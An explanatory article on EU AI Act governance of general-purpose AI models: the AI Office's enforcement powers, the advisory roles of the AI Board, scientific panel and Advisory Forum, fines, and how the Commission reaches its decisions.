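# How the EU AI Act divides power between the AI Office, the AI Board and the scientific panel

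## What does the EU supervise directly under the AI Act, and which bodies take part?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, working products such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts these systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses that the law barely regulates. National regulators enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Chapter V of the Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. The EU supervises these developers directly, through the European Commission.

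The Commission does this work through a department called the AI Office. Three bodies give advice: a board of member-state representatives, a panel of independent scientists, and a forum of companies, academics and campaign groups. None of them can order a developer to do anything, and only the Commission takes binding decisions on general-purpose models.

### General-purpose models, providers and systemic risk

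A model is the trained network, and a system is what someone builds around it. Article 3 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a model as general-purpose if it shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that are not yet on the market.

That test contains no number, so the Commission has added a rough one in its guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one addition) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats the figure only as an indication, so a model above it may still be too narrow, and one below it may be general enough.

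The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Under Article 2, the duties apply wherever the provider is based (see Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). So a Californian company that trains a language model and sells access to it in France is a provider, and it must appoint a representative inside the EU. A French firm that then adapts the model for its own customers usually does not become a provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission considers it one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

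Some of these models fall into a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably damage health, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The damage must also be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones, the threshold rises whenever the best models improve, even if the law isn't amended.

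That definition is hard to apply when a company has just finished training a model, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. Unlike the definition, this threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

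If the Californian company learns that its next model will meet the threshold, Article 52 gives it two weeks from then to notify the Commission. With the notice it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Making this argument does not delay the stricter duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end only when the Commission tells the company that it has accepted the argument.

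The Commission can also place a model in the stricter class if its training used less than 10^25 floating-point operations. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used. The Commission also mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools in its questions and answers. Starting six months after designation, the provider may request a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the stricter class while protecting trade secrets.

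Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, or they can choose other means and convince the Commission that these are adequate.

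### The EU institutions behind the law

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and, in a few fields such as competition, also enforces them directly against companies. Twenty-seven Commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission and make decisions together as the "College". Under them are the directorates-general, which are roughly equivalent to a national government's ministries.

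To pass a law like the AI Act, the Commission needs both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. The Act's first amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was passed this way. The Commission published the package containing it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and Parliament and the Council adopted the final text of the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026.

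The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of EU law and can annul Commission decisions. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Regulations, delegated acts and implementing acts

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to copy it into their own law. AI changes too quickly for every detail to be fixed in advance, and the Act leaves many of them to the Commission, which settles them through delegated acts and implementing acts. Member states have far more say over implementing acts than over delegated acts.

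The Commission uses *delegated acts* to change or supplement less essential parts of the law, such as the 10^25 threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII. It consults national experts while drafting, and Parliament and Council receive every document at the same time as those experts, according to the Act's recitals (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XI*). Nobody votes on the draft before the Commission adopts it, but under Article 97 Parliament or Council can object within a set period afterwards, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

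The Commission uses an *implementing act* to set out how the law will work in practice, and the member states do vote on the draft first. Under Article 98, drafts go to a committee of national representatives, which follows the general EU rules in Regulation (EU) No 182/2011. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote. A draft passes with a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If a majority of that size votes against the draft, the Commission may not adopt it, though it can amend it or take it to an appeal committee. Often there is no qualified majority either way. The Commission may then usually adopt the draft, with exceptions that include measures to protect health or safety and drafts that more than half of the member states oppose.

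Article 68 required the Commission to set up the scientific panel through an implementing act, which it did in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454. This procedure gave the member states a vote on the panel's rules, but the Commission selects the panel's members without such a vote.

When the Commission designates an individual model as posing systemic risk, Article 52 provides for no committee vote and no objection by Parliament or the Council. The provider's remedy is to challenge the designation in court.

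### The AI Office and the three advisory bodies

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and made it subject to that department's yearly management plan. The Office investigates possible breaches and helps prepare the Commission's decisions.

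Article 88, in Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. A national regulator that wants one of these powers used against a model provider has to ask the Commission to use it.

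| Body | Members | Who appoints them | What it can do | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff in DG CONNECT | The Commission | Supervise providers, investigate, prepare decisions | Only as part of the Commission, whose decisions bind providers |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Each member state, for three years, renewable once | Advise the Commission and the states, help national authorities to coordinate | No |
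| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | The Commission, for two years, renewable | Advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities; send qualified alerts | No |
| Advisory Forum | 174 stakeholders and five permanent members | The Commission, except for the permanent members, whom the Act names | Give opinions and recommendations on request | No |

The AI Board and the committee that votes on implementing acts both consist of national representatives, but the committee can stop a draft rule, while the Board can only advise. Under Article 65, one of the national representatives chairs the Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Office also acts as the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda. The 2024 decision has it provide administrative support to the panel and the forum as well, so all three advisory bodies depend on the department they advise for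 their practical arrangements.

Of the four bodies, the Advisory Forum is the furthest removed from decision-making. Article 67 requires its membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and larger firms. Its permanent members are the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The European Commission chose 174 people and organisations for the other seats from more than 700 applications. The forum elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. It gives opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission" and, unlike the scientific panel, has no power under the Act to raise an alarm without being asked. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the Act's governance, similarly distinguishes the panel, whose experts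 must be independent and help directly with enforcement, from the forum, which brings in people with a stake in the outcome.

The forum also started late. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that the selection ended nine months after applications closed. It says the Commission therefore lacked organised advice from stakeholders in the first half of 2026, while working on guidelines for other parts of the Act. The Fundamental Rights Agency (2026) dates the first meeting to 19 June 2026.

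### When the rules took effect

The Commission's decision creating the AI Office took effect on 21 February 2024, before the Act that the Office enforces entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another twelve months. According to the European Commission, the AI Office used that year to collect information from providers and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risk. It still prefers such talks to its other tools.

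The Commission announced the members of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, ten months after model providers' duties began. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, among other changes, widened the AI Office's powers. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules against model providers, including through fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

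## What can the AI Office do, and who in the Commission decides?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, and prepare orders and fines. A single Commissioner or a senior official can approve routine investigative steps, but a fine needs the agreement of the College, which consists of all 27 Commissioners.

The table shows when the Commission can use each power and what part the AI Board plays.

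| Power | When the Commission can use it | Role of the Board |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | At any time; a complaint from a firm that builds on the model may prompt it | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | At any time for documents that the Act obliges the provider to keep; for anything else, when it needs the information to check compliance or the scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Article 91 gives it none |
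| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | When the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks | The AI Office must consult it first |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate"; for measures against a systemic risk, only after an evaluation has raised serious concern | Article 93 gives it none |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | When the provider of a model with systemic risk offers them | Article 93 gives it none |
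| Fines (Article 101) | When a provider has broken the rules or obstructed the Commission, intentionally or negligently | The Commission informs it "as appropriate" |

Article 90, which covers the scientific panel's alerts, also requires the AI Office to inform the Board of any measure under Articles 91 to 94. Because this requirement appears in the article on alerts, it is debatable whether it applies when there has been no alert. The Board cannot veto anything in either case.

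*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the main powers as escalating from requesting information to evaluating a model to ordering changes. The Act only partly requires that order. Before evaluating a model for compliance, the Commission must find the provider's information insufficient. If it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model without that finding. It can also fine a provider without any evaluation.

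### Monitoring and complaints

The AI Office can monitor a provider without suspecting it of a violation. Article 89, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Office to take "the necessary actions" to check compliance, including whether companies that signed a code of practice follow it. The Commission has promised these companies "increased trust" and says it will focus on whether they follow the code. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs the site, thinks this may make outsiders' reports of problems more important.

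Article 89 gives downstream providers, the firms that build AI systems on a model, the right to complain directly to the Commission. Suppose a French company builds a tool for hospitals on an American company's model, and the American company never sends it the information about the model's limits that Article 53 requires. The French company can file a complaint, which must name a contact point at the model provider, describe the facts, cite the relevant provisions and explain why the French company thinks the provider broke them.

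The Commission opened a channel for such complaints two days before its enforcement powers began, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Firms can write in any official EU language but must identify themselves. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a firm whose product depends on the model may still hesitate to accuse its supplier. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

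The Commission commits to examining each complaint, but Article 89 does not oblige it to open a case or to answer by a deadline. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first let the complainant give its views.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the Act (European Commission consolidated text), the Commission can ask providers for the documentation they are already required to draw up, such as the technical description of a model and, for models with systemic risk, the records of its testing. It can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible for what they send.

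Before it sends a request, the AI Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". Articles 92 and 93 give it the same option before a request for access to a model and before an order. The Office can use these talks to ask how the company tests its models internally and what safeguards it has.

The Act's structured dialogues are more formal than the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission expects to intensify. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission's procedural rules do not mention technical compliance dialogues, but under them any step taken for an investigation restarts the period.

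### Testing a model

The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it can investigate systemic risks only in models in the more strictly regulated class. Article 92 of the Act mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for a risk investigation, but the Commission can start one without an alert. It must consult the Board first but can proceed even if the Board objects.

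Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software send queries to the model) or other technical means, "including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* describes what this access can involve. A committee of member-state representatives gave its opinion on the draft. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers.

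The regulation lets the Commission ask for much more than API access, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), access to the computers it runs on, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. With the weights, testers can study the model without any filters the company applies to the answers it returns through an API.

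The Commission has to adopt a decision that specifies the tools, the conditions and the deadline, and it may also set minimum response speeds for the model. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. The regulation's stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the logs would learn which weaknesses the Commission was looking for.

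Outside experts can carry out the tests on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose people through an open call, or hire them under the EU's general financial rules. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. If so, a ban on experts with recent provider contracts might have left the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint.

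### Orders, commitments and emergency measures

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It can also request steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Finally, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

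The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company that neglects those duties. But before it can demand specific steps against a systemic risk under Article 93, it apparently has to evaluate the model, which requires consulting the Board. So the member states are consulted through the Board before such a demand, even though Article 93 does not mention them.

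Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawal or recall, the harshest measures. They need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a recall would be hard to defend in court if a smaller change would have solved the problem.

Under the Act, these measures are all "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 93 does not expressly oblige providers to comply, and derives the duty from their general obligation under Article 53 to cooperate with the Commission. These articles do not let the Commission itself shut down a model. If anyone can download a model's weights, a recall would do little about the copies already in circulation.

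A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. It might promise to add a safeguard against misuse and to report on how well it works. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a finding that they broke the law. He thinks the tool could work well if the Commission uses it early and openly, but that providers would learn that the Office avoids confrontation if it accepted vague assurances. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the information behind the closing decision was wrong or incomplete, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

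The same regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is a *prima facie* finding of an infringement (one that looks justified at first sight) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. Parliament and the Council empowered the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A provider that received an emergency order could argue that this power does not cover a new kind of order. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model without an evaluation, and that the regulation only sets out how it does so in urgent cases. No court has had to decide between these readings.

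### Procedural rights and fines

Article 94, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspections. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case the hearing takes place afterwards.

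For fines the rules are more detailed. Under Article 101, in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93; or
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

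The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. It is 7.5 per cent for a provider with a turnover of €200 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its turnover. Article 101 has no lower cap for small firms, but it requires fines to be proportionate.

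Under Article 101, the maximum fine is the same on all four grounds, including withholding information and refusing access to a model. This removes an incentive to hide evidence, since a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to hand over documents that would prove a more serious breach. Christoph, however, gives a lower cap for those two grounds, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. On those figures, the provider with €10 billion in turnover would risk €100 million instead of €300 million. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), to which the law firm Steptoe attaches it in *EU AI Act Decoded*. That provision punishes false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before they go on sale.

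When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made to the Commission or in a code of practice. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day of delay, but it empowers the Commission to impose only fines.

Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It also gains access to the case file at this point, receiving the documents mentioned in the findings with business secrets redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it hires can normally read the file without redactions. Access does not extend to internal documents of the Commission, the Board, the Advisory Forum or the scientific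 panel, so a provider may have to answer a case that began with the panel's warning without seeing the panel's internal discussions.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continued, from the day it ended. Each investigative step restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time when a case is before the Court of Justice. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

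### Who signs the decision

The Act assigns some tasks to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission", but these are not two authorities, because the Office is part of the Commission. For example, the Office conducts evaluations, but the Commission requests the access needed for them. The Office also holds structured dialogues, and the Commission makes the resulting commitments binding.

The European Commission's January 2024 decision creating the AI Office requires it to follow the Commission's internal processes. The Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), allow only a Commissioner to propose a decision to the College of Commissioners. The AI Office therefore cannot propose a fine itself. It has to convince its own department, DG CONNECT, and then the responsible Commissioner, currently Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President for Technological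 Sovereignty.

The President sets the agenda, and a Commissioner who wants the College to discuss a decision must normally ask the President at least nine working days before the meeting. The Commissioners' chiefs of staff meet each week to prepare the agenda, and if they agree on an item, the College may adopt it without debate. If the College votes, each Commissioner has one vote, and the decision needs a majority of all members, 14 of the 27, even if some are absent. The meetings are confidential, but the minutes record the outcome of a vote.

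The College can adopt a decision at a meeting or by written procedure, in which the draft circulates among the Commissioners. It can also use an *empowerment*, which authorises one Commissioner to adopt a certain kind of measure in the College's name. The rules provide for that Commissioner to pass the power on to an official such as a director-general, the head of a department. The College can also delegate a power directly to a director-general. Some empowerments cover a single decision. For instance, if a translation is missing, the College can approve a text in principle and empower someone to adopt it once the translation arrives. The Commission keeps a register of general empowerments.

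The Commissioners are collectively responsible for all decisions, which limits how much they can delegate. The Court of Justice explained this limit in two competition cases. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), it accepted that a single Commissioner could order a company to submit to an inspection, because this was a measure of inquiry and therefore ordinary management. In *Commission v BASF and Others* (1994), it held that the College of Commissioners must itself adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine, along with the reasons for it.

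Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation specifies who signs a given decision. If the Court applied the same line to the Act, a Commissioner or director-general could sign a request for information, and probably a decision demanding access to a model, but a fine would have to go to the College. An order to withdraw a model seems closer to a fine, because it could cost a provider far more than €15 million and would require weighing the model's risks against the interests of everyone who uses it. The same probably holds for a decision to accept commitments and close a case.

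The College also deals with matters other than AI, including trade with the countries where most large providers are based. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The same Commissioners would decide on an AI Act fine against an American provider.

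The Commission can also reorganise the Office. Article 88 (as published on activeMind.legal) requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of models to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". A future Commission could apparently move the Office to another department, or merge its teams with others, without asking Parliament or Council to amend the Act.

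### Staff and money

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave Parliament similar numbers, with more than 140 staff in all and over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

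The total of 145 overstates the number of supervisors, because under the January 2024 decision the Office must also promote the development and use of AI in Europe and work on international cooperation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for firm enforcement, counts only about 35 people who work on enforcement. She wants the Office to concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. The compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, which is probably a better measure of the staff available to supervise models, since the Office would need safety specialists to judge an evaluation.

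Under the 2024 decision, DG CONNECT, the Office's parent department, supplies officials from its existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for other staff and for operations. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published after model providers' duties began in August 2025, reports that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, started with £100 million, more than twice as much. The article also reports that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the Institute within the year.

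The think tank Pour Demain considers the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. As Christoph reports, it recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus has made the Office responsible for supervising some AI systems as well as models.

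## What influence do member states have through the AI Board?

National governments can comment on the supervision of general-purpose models through the AI Board, but they cannot block it. The Commission must inform the Board before it acts on a warning from the scientific panel, consult it before evaluating a model, and take account of its opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission can go ahead against the Board's advice in each case. Governments have binding votes under the Act only in a separate committee, and only on the Commission's general rules.

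### Members, votes and sub-groups

Article 65, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each government to choose a representative with the authority to coordinate national regulators and collect information from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer. In its first rules of procedure, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) gave Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway the same status, which allows them to speak but not vote.

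Under those rules the Board tries to reach consensus, but any member can demand a vote. Each state then has one vote, and a proposal needs a simple majority of all members, 14 of the 27. The 14 smallest states, with roughly an eighth of the EU's population, could adopt an opinion that all the others opposed, though the Commission would probably find it easy to ignore. Changes to the rules of procedure need a two-thirds majority, or 18 states.

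The Board can also vote in writing. Members have at least five working days to reply, and silence counts as agreement, so an opinion can pass even if few governments have looked at it closely.

The AI Office is the Board's secretariat and does most of the preparation. It consults the chair on the draft agenda, sends out the papers, normally a week before the meeting, and writes the minutes. If three member states give reasons for adding an item to the draft agenda, the Office "should" add it, and members can still change the agenda when the meeting opens. The Office also chairs the Board's sub-groups, whose members can elect only a co-chair. A government that wants the Board to criticise the AI Office therefore has to work largely from papers the Office prepared.

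The Act requires the Board to have two permanent sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the rules on AI systems. The other is for notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that check certain products before sale. The Board can create more sub-groups, and has done so for technical standards and for regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems). It has also set up a steering group on general-purpose models.

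artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* lists 15 tasks for the Board. Most of them concern the national side of the Act, such as sharing expertise, aligning administrative practice and working out what training national staff need. But the Board can also advise on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, give the Commission opinions on the scientific panel's alerts, and collect the views of individual governments on those alerts. Unlike the Advisory Forum, it can issue opinions on its own initiative. It could tell the Commission, unasked, that it was treating a provider too leniently. Article 66 does not oblige the Commission to reply.

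### Being informed, being consulted and giving an opinion

If the scientific panel warns that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, the Commission can use its investigative powers to assess the warning "after having informed the Board", under the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Board may then give an opinion, but the Commission does not have to wait for it. It could inform the Board and send the provider a request for information on the same day.

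If there has been no alert, the Act does not require the Commission to consult the Board before asking for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has made such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for details of recent safety incidents.

The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Act sets no minimum period for this. If the Office asked for a written vote under the 2024 rules, members would have five working days, and 14 of them could insist on a meeting instead. The Office would then have to call one "as soon as possible", in principle with ten days' notice if the meeting is virtual. A majority of governments could perhaps delay an evaluation by two or three weeks this way. Even that is uncertain, because Article 92 requires consultation and not a formal opinion, so the Office could argue that it had done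 its duty once members had had a fair chance to comment.

Still, the Commission would be unwise to skip the consultation. EU courts can annul a decision if the institution skipped an essential procedural step, and a provider that did not want to open its model to testers would surely argue that the consultation was such a step.

The Board's strongest role used to be in assessing codes of practice. Under the original text of the article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* prints beside the amended one, the AI Office and the Board jointly assessed whether a code covered the providers' duties and published the assessment together. The Board could have blocked a favourable joint assessment by refusing to call a code adequate, which was the closest it came to a veto. But the Act did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed, and only the AI Office's judgment that a code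 was inadequate could open the way to binding rules in its place.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave the assessment to the Commission alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". In EU law this phrase usually means that an authority may depart from an opinion, but must consider it seriously and explain any departure. The Commission and the Board still jointly monitor whether companies achieve a code's aims.

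The Commission and the Board have confirmed two codes as adequate, both before the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. They approved the code for general-purpose models on 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began, and a code on labelling AI-generated content on 9 July 2026. The amendment's new wording will matter only if the Commission and a majority of governments disagree about a code, which has not happened so far.

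### The committee that votes on the Commission's rules

Governments have more power over implementing acts, which they vote on in the Artificial Intelligence Committee under Article 98. A qualified majority there requires at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, whereas votes on the Board do not take population into account.

Governments usually send more senior officials to the appeal committee, which can reconsider a blocked draft. The same result can have different effects in the two committees:

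| Result of the vote | In the first committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission adopts the draft | The Commission adopts the draft |
| No qualified majority, and fewer than 14 states against | The Commission may adopt it, with exceptions such as measures to protect health or safety | The Commission may adopt it |
| No qualified majority, but at least 14 states against | The Commission may not adopt it as it stands | The Commission may adopt it |
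| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it as it stands | The Commission may not adopt it |

Fourteen states of any size can delay a draft, but only a qualified majority can block it permanently. Germany, France, Italy and Spain together have well over half of the EU's population. If these four supported the Commission or abstained, the other 23 states could not stop it from adopting the draft on appeal.

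The regulation that set up the scientific panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), went through this procedure. It states that its measures are "in accordance with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee", the usual formula when a committee has approved a draft. The Commission also consulted the Board on the maximum of 60 experts, and must consult it again on the number for each new term. Governments therefore advised on the panel's size through the Board and voted on the whole text through the committee. The regulation guarantees every member state at least one national on the panel, provided that a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Governments had an obvious interest in that rule, and a binding vote gave them a way to insist on it.

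The committee also approved the European Commission's 2026 regulation on model evaluations and fining procedures, so governments had a vote on the general rules for testing models, including what access the Commission can demand and how it picks outside experts. Governments can only comment when the AI Office wants to test a particular company's model.

The Digital Omnibus has reduced the number of questions on which governments vote. The European Parliament and Council removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts. Two concerned the approval of codes of practice, and the third concerned a template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale. According to the amendment's recitals, codes do not need formal approval because their legal effect is limited. Governments agreed in the Council to exchange their binding vote on all three subjects for an advisory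 role. The Commission must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If the Commission finds a code inadequate and wants to impose common rules instead, those rules must still go through the committee.

### What the Board has done since 2024

The Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024 and its tenth on 18 November 2026. It has spent much of its time promoting AI. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) lists the uptake of AI and the implementation of the Act as topics of the first meeting. At the fifth meeting, in October 2025, the Commission presented a strategy for bringing AI into more industries and reported on its plans for large computing centres, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport.

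At the Board's third meeting, several members asked the AI Office for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). The Office was then about to finish the code of practice for general-purpose models, and it offered an online briefing on the third draft ten days later. After the Office's safety team briefed them on recent technical developments, members also showed "keen interest" in working more closely with the Office on AI safety.

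The members took almost every decision at that meeting by consensus. The exception was a request from the secretariats of two European Parliament committees to attend as observers, which the Board put off for further analysis. One member also raised the issue of how detailed the minutes should be. The Board agreed that representatives who want their position on record must say so when they speak, so the minutes can make the Board look more united than it is.

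Governments have influenced some texts before they were final. The European Commission reports that by the seventh meeting, in March 2026, the labelling code's drafters had included comments that member states sent through the Board. The Board may well have more effect at this stage than through formal opinions, since drafters can accept a suggestion without a vote.

The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed. Three are about technical standards, one explains how the Act fits with the EU's rules on medical devices, and two are the assessments of the codes. Only the August 2025 assessment deals with the duties of general-purpose model providers. The list contains no opinion on a model evaluation or on an alert from the scientific panel.

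At its tenth meeting, the Board discussed recent AI incidents and the automation of AI research, and heard from the heads of the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum. It also endorsed new rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Under the old rules, the chair rotated every six months with the presidency of the Council, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark. Those rules also required the Board to settle a long-term method for choosing its chair by 1 January 2026. The Board missed that deadline by more than ten months, and Ireland, which then held the presidency, chaired the tenth meeting. Under the new rules, the Board will elect its chair for two years. They will first apply at the next meeting, expected in early March 2027.

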